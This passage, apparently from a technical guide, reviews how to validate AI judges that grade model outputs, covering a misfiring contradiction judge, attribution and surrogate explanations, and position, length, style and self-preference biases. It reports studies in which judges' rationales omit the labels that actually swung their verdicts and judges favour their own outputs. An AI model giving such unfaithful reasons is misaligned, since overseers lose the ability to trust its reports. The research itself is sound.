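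These results describe the labels and do not prove that any judge relies on surface cues. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and judges' verdicts on MT-bench, the benchmark whose labels were easiest to predict. The cues may also be partly legitimate on MT-bench, since people may prefer longer answers because they explain more. Chen and colleagues could not separate this explanation from a simple preference for length.

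They also argue that the problem appears mainly when the classifier sees pairs, because its results on single responses looked harmless. Their figures do not support this, because they compare percentages for pairs with kappas for single responses, and 62.4% looks much higher than 0.303. When both are measured by kappa, the classifiers' result on RewardBench was lower for pairs (0.249) than for single responses (0.303), and on MT-bench it was only slightly higher for pairs (0.348 against 0.300).

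### A judge that answered the wrong question

A judge can also follow its instructions correctly and still measure the wrong construct. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes a case from his own research on teams of AI agents. In each team, a planner, a booking agent and an agent that gave advice about things like weather and restaurants worked together to plan a trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and compared teams whose agents exchanged no messages with teams in which every agent saw the others' full output.

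In the first version of the paper (June 2026), Rodrigues reported a higher rate of hallucinations, or false statements, when the agents saw one another's output (0.658 against 0.492). He concluded that one agent's error had spread to its teammates. In a later version of the experiment, a judge received six facts about the trip and listed those that an agent's output contradicted. The average share of contradicted facts, or contradiction rate, rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with a fact. If the trip is to Barcelona and the planner writes that the booking record wrongly lists Lisbon, the judge flags the mention of Lisbon, even though the planner has caught the mistake.

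Rodrigues could not recheck the first experiment because he had not saved the agents' outputs. He had saved those from the later one. Three new judges labelled each fact in those outputs, recording whether the agent asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed one to another source, gave the correct value or did not mention the fact. A judge that flags every mention adds the first two together:

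change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

When agents could see one another's output, they mentioned wrong values more often but did not assert them more often. The 95% interval for the change in assertions ran from −0.0458 to 0.0041. In 49 of 50 outputs from the planner and the adviser, the agent attributed the wrong destination to another source, and in the other it gave the correct destination.

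The size of the false effect follows from the design. The planner and the adviser wrote five of every eight outputs that the judges scored, and the booking agent's error affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If all of those outputs mentioned both errors without accepting either, they would raise the contradiction rate by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. They actually raised it by 0.204.

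Rodrigues withdrew his original conclusion, but the new one is also uncertain because it rests on ten trials with shared output and no person has yet checked the new labels. The agents' instructions also told them to point out discrepancies, which may have made them less likely to accept the error. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition, assertions of wrong values fell by 0.0505 if two Claude judges had to agree, but rose by 0.0161 if either judge's label was enough. Some errors may therefore spread, though far fewer than the original judge's labels indicated.

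The three new judges largely reproduced the false effect when Rodrigues counted every mention, so a more capable judge would not have solved the problem. In Kane's terms, the scoring inference failed because the question given to the judge did not match the construct. Choosing between systems by the original score would also favour agents that ignore a teammate's mistake over agents that report it.

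The two-sided test can expose this kind of mismatch before an evaluator relies on the scores. The medical company could give its judge the sentence "Aspirin is safe for a child with chickenpox" and then the sentence "Some websites say aspirin is safe for a child with chickenpox, but it isn't". Only the first gives dangerous advice. If the judge flags both, the company should check whether its prompt tells the judge to assess what the reply recommends or only to look for a false claim.

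## Explaining why a grader gave a score

An edit test covers only the edits somebody thinks to try. If the company does not suspect that its judge penalises the word "probably", it will not remove the word and have the judge grade the reply again. An explanation of the score could suggest what to test.

Suppose the judge gives the cautious reply about aspirin a 6 for correctness. An input attribution divides that score among the words of the reply, and might show that "probably" lowered it by a point. A surrogate model, which is a simpler model that predicts the judge's scores from named features, might show that replies with more hedging words score lower. The judge's written rationale might be that the reply is accurate but lacks detail. Any of these explanations could be wrong about what determined the score.

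### Attributing a score to words

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, is a common method of attribution. It starts from an empty input and gradually turns it into the reply by scaling up the numbers that represent each word. Along the way, it measures how quickly the score changes as each word's numbers grow:

attribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the path from b to x

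Here x is the reply, b is the empty input and F is the scorer. The attributions add up to the reply's score minus the empty input's score. Suppose a scorer adds 4 points only when a reply contains both "avoid" and "aspirin", so that F = 4 × x₁ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ both rise from 0 to 1 along the path from the empty input to the reply. Deleting either word would remove all 4 points, so an evaluator using deletion would credit the two words with 8 points in total. The average slope for each word along the path is 2, so integrated gradients gives each word 2 points.

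The calculation requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot apply it to a judge available only as an online service.

If the attributions are right, deleting the words with the lowest attributions should hardly change the score. Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) tested this on two neural essay scorers, SkipFlow and a memory network, in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*. When they deleted the 20% of words with the lowest attributions, the memory network's scores changed by about 1%. In an earlier study, deleting a similar number of words at random lowered scores by 20%. The attributions therefore identified words that the scores depended on.

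The attributions also showed strange scoring. SkipFlow gave almost no credit to anything after the first 30% of an essay. The memory network used the whole essay but often gave more weight to words like "is" and "a" than to "listening" or "exercise". When the researchers put a false statement at the start of an essay, about 70% of the statement's words ranked in the top fifth by attribution. They called this "word-soup" scoring. SkipFlow gave one essay 20 points out of 30, and 21 to an incoherent version that kept only the 40% of words with the highest attributions.

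Attribution shows which words affected a score, but not why. A high value for "is" could reflect grammar, length or a quirk of the training essays, and Parekh and colleagues found no pattern in which words raised or lowered scores. An essay with most of its words missing is also unlike anything in the training data, so its score may be a poor guide to how the network scores normal essays. Both scorers are far smaller and older than current graders, so the study is more useful as an early example of the method than as evidence about graders in use today.

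### Fitting a simpler model to the scorer

A surrogate can describe a scorer in terms a teacher would recognise. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) built surrogates for six essay scorers based on Microsoft's language model DeBERTa. The scorers covered three writing tasks for American pupils in Grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses to each. For each task, one scorer marked Expression and another marked Conventions, which covers grammar, usage and mechanics. The scorers' weighted kappas with human marks were between 0.78 and 0.89.

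The researchers described each response with 61 features, such as average clause length, vocabulary and word overlap between neighbouring sentences. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict DeBERTa's score from these features. They did not use the human marks in this step, because the aim was to reproduce DeBERTa's scoring, including its mistakes.

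Before interpreting a surrogate, an evaluator has to check its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the scorer. Hemenway and Wolfe trained each forest on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest:

R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting DeBERTa's scores) / (squared deviation of those scores from their mean)

R² was between 0.81 and 0.95. The researchers also sorted the features into six familiar groups, such as cohesion and grammar, and fitted a linear regression to the group averages. This regression is easier to explain to a teacher, but its R² was only 0.33 to 0.57, even on the responses used to fit it. Its weights would therefore mostly have explained how the regression worked rather than how the grader scored.

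The researchers used SHAP to find out which features mattered. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the average is 3.0 and an essay's predicted score is 3.8, SHAP might assign +0.5 to cohesion, +0.4 to vocabulary and −0.1 to clause length. A feature's importance is the average size of its contributions across essays, ignoring their signs.

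Hemenway and Wolfe then asked how much of the importance belonged to features that the scoring rubric called for. One researcher had listed in advance which features corresponded to each part of the rubric. Alignment was the listed features' share of the total importance of the top 15 features. It was 90% to 95% for Expression and 12% to 18% for Conventions.

The leading features for Expression included cohesion, precise vocabulary and range of expression, which matched its rubric well because the rubric covers development, organisation and style. The researchers had designed several of these features with the rubric in mind, so some of the match was by design. For Conventions, the leading features included measures of grammar, consistent usage and control of complex sentences, but cohesion and completeness were again prominent. The two traits shared 15 to 18 of their top 20 features, so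 much of the contrast arises because the same cohesion measure counts as a match for Expression and a mismatch for Conventions.

Hemenway and Wolfe decline to call the Conventions scorers invalid because three explanations fit the result equally well. The features may measure grammar too crudely, the researcher's list may leave out legitimate connections, or the scorers may actually rely on cohesion and completeness. The first is easy to believe, because a surrogate cannot give importance to a quality that none of its features captures. One grammar feature detected only certain errors of subject–verb agreement, and another was the share of words already in their dictionary form.

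This caution is reasonable and also applies to Expression. The measure called "cohesion strength", which ranked first for all six scorers, combines the overlap between sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness" rises with the number of sentences until there are five. A scorer that rewarded length could therefore appear to reward organisation. Adding grammatical errors to essays without changing their length or cohesion would help show whether Conventions scores depend on grammar. Varying length and cohesion separately would help show how each affects Expression scores.

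High fidelity on ordinary essays is also weaker evidence than it seems. If good organisation and length usually occur together, a surrogate that uses length can reproduce the scores of a grader that uses organisation. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 across all of a medical chatbot's replies could still predict the judge's scores poorly for the few dangerous ones.

### Predicting a verdict from the judge's own criteria

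When a judge scores several criteria before giving an overall verdict, those scores are themselves a kind of explanation. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether they account for the verdict. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, always on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a regression:

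overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

A second version added the square of each score and the product of each pair. The unexplained share is 1 minus the higher of the two R² values.

| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
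| QwQ 32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

Overall quality may not be a linear sum of the criteria, since a dangerous answer is bad however stylish it is. The second regression partly tests this possibility by letting the effect of one criterion depend on another, and it explained only two to four percentage points more.

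The regression is still open to another version of the objection, because it uses the same weights for every question, while the prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for the particular task. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half of the questions and entirely on style for the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and equally variable. The regression would explain only 50% of the variance, even though the judge followed its own criteria perfectly. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the regression with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but the figures in the table come from a single set of weights.

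Missing scores also complicate the DeepSeek figures. The researchers recorded a tie when software could not extract a score, which happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores with reasoning off in the first two sets of conditions they tested. Even so, varying weights and missing scores would need to have very large effects to account for 90% unexplained variance, and the company should not present such a judge's criterion scores as the reasons for its verdicts.

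A high R² would also be inconclusive, because a judge could form an overall impression and copy it into all five criteria, which would then predict the verdict perfectly. Feuer and colleagues therefore also checked whether the criteria all measured a single factor. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Another check, HTMT, divides the average correlation between scores on different criteria by the typical correlation between scores on the same criterion across questions. For example, if correctness scores correlate at 0.6 across questions, style scores also correlate at 0.6, and correctness correlates with style at 0.54, HTMT is 0.54/0.6, or 0.9. By convention, a value above 0.85 means that two criteria overlap too much to count as separate.

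They also used factor analysis to check whether each criterion related more strongly to its own factor than to the others. Correctness, completeness and style were highly consistent across questions but only moderately distinct from one another. Conciseness was more distinct but had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts. As with the halo effect, overlap alone does not prove that judges confuse the criteria, so an evaluator also needs to test them on answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another.

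### Whether a rationale reflects the verdict

A judge generates text one word at a time, so a rationale written before the verdict sometimes influences it, but one written afterwards cannot. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before their verdicts. On difficult questions, the consistency of Qwen3 30B worsened by 52%, while stronger models such as DeepSeek V3 held steady or improved slightly. The explanation clearly affected the weaker judge's verdicts, but this doesn't prove that its stated reasons determined them.

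A simple check of a rationale is whether it supports the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses a second model to look for contradictions, such as a rejection followed by an argument that the code is correct. Passing this check does not show that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators read a judge's rationales for verdicts that disagreed with human labels and tried to infer which verdict each rationale supported. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%.

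A stronger test changes an irrelevant detail and checks whether the rationale mentions it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one story and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. The table gives the results for the stories. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label.

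| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Rationales that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Rationales that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A faithful judge need not mention a label that made no difference, so low percentages are not always a fault. But a shift of 71 points means at least 71 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict after the swap. The label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs, and so over a third of all verdicts, yet Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date.

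A rationale that mentions a label is also weak evidence that the label influenced the verdict. On the factual answers, Qwen3 235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. All six judges are older models and were prompted to give the verdict before the reason, so judges that reason first may do better.

Requiring a judge to give evidence before its verdict may help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five small judges compare summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases with the same content. One procedure required the judge to write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes alone. When true labels for who had written the summaries replaced false ones, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts under this procedure, compared with 76% to 85% when they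 gave a verdict directly. The procedure also produced many more ties, which is correct for paraphrases but leaves open how well the procedure works on summaries that differ in quality. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that when false labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations still changed a great deal, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is hard to interpret because unrelated texts would normally be about 0.5 apart on that scale, and two explanations of the same verdict should be closer. Rewording is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a judge can give the same reason in different words.

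A judge can faithfully report its reasons for a score even when those reasons are bad. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human raters and found less than 40% consistency even for the strongest models. A judge that rewarded a confident tone would do badly on this comparison if it said so, and well if it instead invented the reasons a doctor would give.

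### Do rationales help people catch errors?

The closest evidence comes from a study of test questions rather than grading. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. With explanations, participants accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest for any form of help tested, so the explanations did more than increase trust in the model.

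Participants still missed more than half of the model's errors. The benefit also depends on how accurate the model is. If doctors reviewed a judge that was right 90% of the time and behaved like these participants, about 85% of their final verdicts would be correct (0.9 × 0.892 + 0.1 × 0.475), because they would overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Experts might well do better, but the company should test this by giving some doctors the verdicts with rationales and others the verdicts alone, using replies for which it knows the right answer.

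Having another model check the rationales may not solve the problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three judges to rate explanations of why an AI system had denied a request. The judges gave the reasons in 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But a randomly chosen faithful explanation got a higher rating than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 54% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

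### Using an explanation in a validity argument

In Kane's terms, an explanation is mainly evidence about the scoring inference. It can count directly against that inference, since SkipFlow could not have been a valid measure of a whole essay if it ignored most of the text. Supporting the inference is harder, because the company must show that the explanation describes the grader and that the qualities it identifies belong to the construct. Hemenway and Wolfe made good progress on the first requirement, but their data could not show whether the second was met.

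A plausible rationale satisfies neither requirement. Suppose the judge gives a 9 to the reply that calls aspirin safe, and writes that the reply is clear, direct and medically sound. It might write the same about a correct reply, so the rationale does not help the company tell the two apart. Specific claims are more useful because somebody can check them. If the judge writes that the reply warns about Reye's syndrome and it does not, a doctor can reject that reason without knowing how the judge works. If the reason is that "probably" makes the advice unclear, the company can delete the word and see whether the score rises.

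## Preferences for position, length, style and the grader's own text

Some irrelevant influences on judges are common enough that the company should test for them even if no explanation points to them. A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears, how long it is, how it is formatted or which model wrote it. A different experiment isolates each of these preferences:

| Preference | What the evaluator changes | What must stay equal |
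|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two answers | The answers themselves |
| Length | The number of words | The information in the answer |
| Style | The formatting, such as headings and lists | The content |
| Own text | Whether the judge's model or another model wrote the answer | Quality as people rate it |

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges had preferences for position, length and their own answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured many such biases by editing the material being judged and checking whether the verdict changed. Position is the easiest bias to test this way because swapping two answers leaves both unchanged, while a judge's preference for its own text is the hardest because answers by different models are rarely equally good.

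### A swap test on 100 pairs

Suppose the company compares two chatbots, X and Y, on 100 questions, and the judge sees each pair of replies in both orders.

| Judge's behaviour | Pairs | Choice with X first | Choice with Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X both times | 40 | X | X |
| Picks Y both times | 30 | Y | Y |
| Picks whichever reply comes first | 25 | X | Y |
| Picks whichever reply comes second | 5 | Y | X |

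Chatbot X wins 65 of 100 comparisons when its replies come first and 45 of 100 when they come second, so the order decides which chatbot looks better. Averaging the two orders gives X a win rate of 55%. The judge's preference for the first reply cancels out because it adds ten points in one order and subtracts ten in the other.

The average includes 30 pairs on which the judge's verdict depends on the order, and it gives X half a win for each, regardless of the quality of X's reply. If doctors prefer X's reply on 24 of the 30 and agree with the judge on the other 70, X should have 64 wins instead of 55. Averaging also produces a tie on each of these 30 pairs, so it doesn't help the company decide which of the two replies to show a parent.

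The judge's net preference for the first position is 20 pairs (25 − 5). A judge that picked the first reply on 15 pairs and the second on another 15 would have the same number of unstable pairs but a net preference of zero. The company should therefore report both figures. It should also rerun some pairs without swapping them, since some verdicts change between identical calls.

A judge's verdict is less likely to be correct if it changes when the answers swap positions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the correct answers in JudgeBench. When the swap changed a judge's choice, its original verdict was correct only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. When the choice stayed the same, the verdict was correct 60–69% of the time, so stable verdicts were often wrong too.

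### Position bias in recent judges

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the Rasch study of the same name, concludes that position bias is now negligible. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, and none had a net preference for either position above 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same position. But position bias reached 0.192 among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on ordinary answers.

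Two other papers found large position effects. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries from SummEval in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 comparisons, and whichever came first both times in one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, found that eight judges were inconsistent an average of 31.4% of the time when the answers were swapped. The most stable judge was inconsistent 24.4% of the time. Some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary variation between calls.

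The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o mini favoured the second summary by 273 comparisons to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model mostly chose the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The second result is weaker evidence because it covers only 29 questions and the better answers may have come first more often. Still, it would be risky to measure a judge's position bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

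### What a judge does when the answers are equally good

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, propose a datasheet for judges similar to one for a measuring instrument. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. For a judge, it is how often the judge declares a winner when both answers are blank or identical. The datasheet includes three more probes:

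- pairs that make the same required points in different words;
- a ladder of answers, each with all the points of the one below and at least one more, which reveals the smallest difference the judge can detect;
- a stricter instruction about when to declare a tie.

The researchers tested three open-weight judges that could answer "tie". This table shows what they did with 60 pairs that made the same points, each presented in both orders:

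| Judge | Same answer both times | Same position both times | One choice, one tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B both almost always picked a winner. Llama nearly always chose by position, while Qwen 2.5 14B had a stable preference for one wording on 27 pairs. Averaging the two orders would not remove that preference. On the ladder, both Qwen judges usually detected a difference of one point, while Llama needed a difference of four to choose the better answer at least 75% of the time.

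Llama also declared a winner in two-thirds of the tests with blank or identical answers. An October 2026 revision of the paper attributes this entirely to the 80 tests with blank answers. Llama never declared a winner in the 40 tests with identical text. The blank tests repeated only two prompts, so they provide little evidence of how Llama grades real text.

Llama looked unbiased on identical answers but chose by position on 58 of the 60 reworded pairs. Soumik measured position bias only on identical answers, so may have missed it for a similar reason. Evaluators should test for position bias with answers that are worded differently but about equally good.

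The stricter tie instruction reduced how often Qwen 2.5 32B declared a winner among the same-quality pairs from 26% of calls to zero. It also reduced the judge's detection of a one-point difference from 94% to 50%. The judge called all the missed differences ties, and it still detected every five-point difference. Usami and colleagues first concluded that the instruction had changed only the judge's threshold for declaring a winner and not its ability to distinguish answers, but they withdrew this claim in the revision.

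The revision also tests judges on less artificial material. On 102 questions from RewardBench 2, two Qwen judges passed the test with duplicate answers, but with a strict tie instruction neither chose the benchmark's preferred answer often enough to pass. A run with 485 questions passed overall, but under the strict instruction the judge chose the preferred answer for only 37.7% of the questions about following precise instructions. The company should choose its tie instruction according to which error is worse, and check the results for each type of question.

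An irrelevant third answer can also change a verdict. Usami and colleagues showed Qwen3.8 pairs of programs that did the same thing. It declared a tie every time, but only 86% of the time after they added a faulty third program that could not win. Another judge, gpt-oss, was unaffected.

### Longer answers and formatted answers

Soumik measured length bias by pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The test for style bias paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. In this table, a score of zero means no preference, and a positive score means the judge favoured the longer or formatted answer.

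| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The judges disagreed about length but all favoured Markdown to some extent. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. They could recognise missing content, even though three of them favoured padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded versions, so the Gemini judges' preference may be partly for text from a related model.

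These length scores seem to conflict with the near-zero correlations between length and verdicts that Norman and colleagues found on MT-bench. Length may decide the verdict mainly when two answers are otherwise close, as Soumik's were by design. Better judges may also be less susceptible to length bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that adding the same harmless padding to answers produced a bias of 0.547 in Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, but about 0.13 in a stronger model from MiniMax.

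People may find a list easier to read, so a preference for formatting is not always a bias. To check this against human preference, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the most extreme judges clearly chose Markdown far more often than these two did.

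### When the judge's own answer might be better

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models which were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. However, a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Suppose the judge's own answer is better than a rival's on 60 of 100 questions. The judge picks its own answer on 57 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40, or 73 times in total. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide the excess of 13 into two parts:

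excess = undeserved wins − deserved wins the judge missed = 16 − 3 = 13

Even the 16 undeserved wins may not be due to self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it might pick a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival. If the judge picks the replacement on 14 of the 40 questions, only two of its 16 undeserved wins are evidence of favouritism.

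They reran four earlier studies with this control, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. This table shows Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions:

| Judge size (parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
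| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and did not favour their own answers over other bad ones, although they look the most biased without the control. The larger judges chose their own inferior answers less often, but authorship accounted for more of those choices. These models are from 2024, and a panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior. The control matches quality only roughly, because two answers that both lost to the rival may not be equally bad.

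Other designs compare judges on the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a gold judgment of the answer's quality from the score that the judge gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a paper on medical evaluation, compares ranks instead:

answer rank bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

If outside judges rank an answer second, third and fourth, and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 3 − 1 = 2. This measure controls for differences in quality between answers, but it does not show why the judges disagree. A model that has wrongly learned that aspirin is safe for children may give that advice and score it highly without recognising the text as its own. Whether or not the model recognises its own text, a company should not use the model behind its chatbot as the only judge.

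Judges can also favour outputs from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own outputs, so any favouritism must be towards other models from the same family. The paper cites evidence from Pombal and colleagues that same-family preference persists when judges use rubrics. Familiarity may be one reason, since Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge.

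Li and colleagues use "preference leakage" to mean a judge's bias towards models trained on its outputs. An evaluator could test for it by training two copies of one model, one on Judge A's replies and the other on Judge B's, and having both judges compare the copies. If each judge favours the copy trained on its own replies more than doctors do, the training data is a likely cause.

### Order swapping and length control

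Soumik tested swapping the order of the answers as a remedy for position preference, calling each judge twice and recording a tie when its verdicts differed. This table shows agreement with the human labels on MT-bench and with the correct labels on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive.

| Judge | MT-bench: one order | MT-bench: both orders | LLMBar: one order | LLMBar: both orders |
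|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping helped a little on MT-bench, where people sometimes declared ties, and hurt on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. Most of the loss on LLMBar comes from this scoring rule and would disappear if a tie earned half a point, because when a judge picks a different answer in each order, one of its verdicts must be correct. The company could also send these pairs to a doctor instead of recording a tie.

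Swapping the order of the answers and judging again doubles the number of calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests checking only a few pairs of closely matched systems, where position bias is usually strongest. *Will the Judge Flip?* predicted unstable verdicts from the judge's activations during a single call, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Asking graders to reason step by step reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the bias remained. Combining this reasoning with a rubric and swapped answer orders raised Claude's agreement on MT-bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but lowered Llama's on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. If formatting is not part of what the grader is meant to measure, a simpler remedy is to remove it from both answers before judging.

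For length, Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction in 2024, the length-controlled win rate. In simplified form, the evaluator fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that X wins = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

The coefficient γ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The evaluator then sets the difference in length to zero and calculates how often X would have won. If X wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If its extra length contributes 0.30 of that, the corrected log-odds are 0.11 and the win rate falls to about 53%.

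This correction treats any benefit of length as bias. If X's replies are longer because they tell parents when to see a doctor, the regression may remove credit that X deserves. Like averaging over orders, it corrects the overall win rate but not individual verdicts. The company must estimate γ separately for each judge, because a correction that suited Llama would worsen the effect of Claude's preference for shorter answers. Soumik found no prompting or voting method that reduced length bias in every judge.

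### Why a panel can keep its members' biases

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed panels of judges from different model families, hoping that the judges' biases would cancel out. This works only for biases that differ between judges. If Soumik's five judges formed a panel, their average score for length would be +0.18, because Claude and GPT-4o would offset some of the other judges' preference for longer answers. Their average for Markdown would be +0.53, because all five favor it.

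Independent votes cancel random errors, but voting can strengthen a bias the judges share. If three judges each independently choose the Markdown answer 80% of the time, the majority will choose it about 90% of the time, because each vote is already more likely to go to that answer.

Judges' errors are also far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel:

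effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, compared with an average of 67.5% for its members and 71.8% for the best member. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge. A company without labels might still do better with a panel than with a randomly chosen judge.

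Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, the difference was statistically significant only if the analysis ignored these shared errors. Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of at least 0.94 in panels made up of copies of a Qwen3 model.

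Disagreement between judges can reveal problems. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google recommends scoring the same output with at least two models to spot differences. Comparing their scores would not reveal a bias that both models share, so the company also needs doctors' labels.

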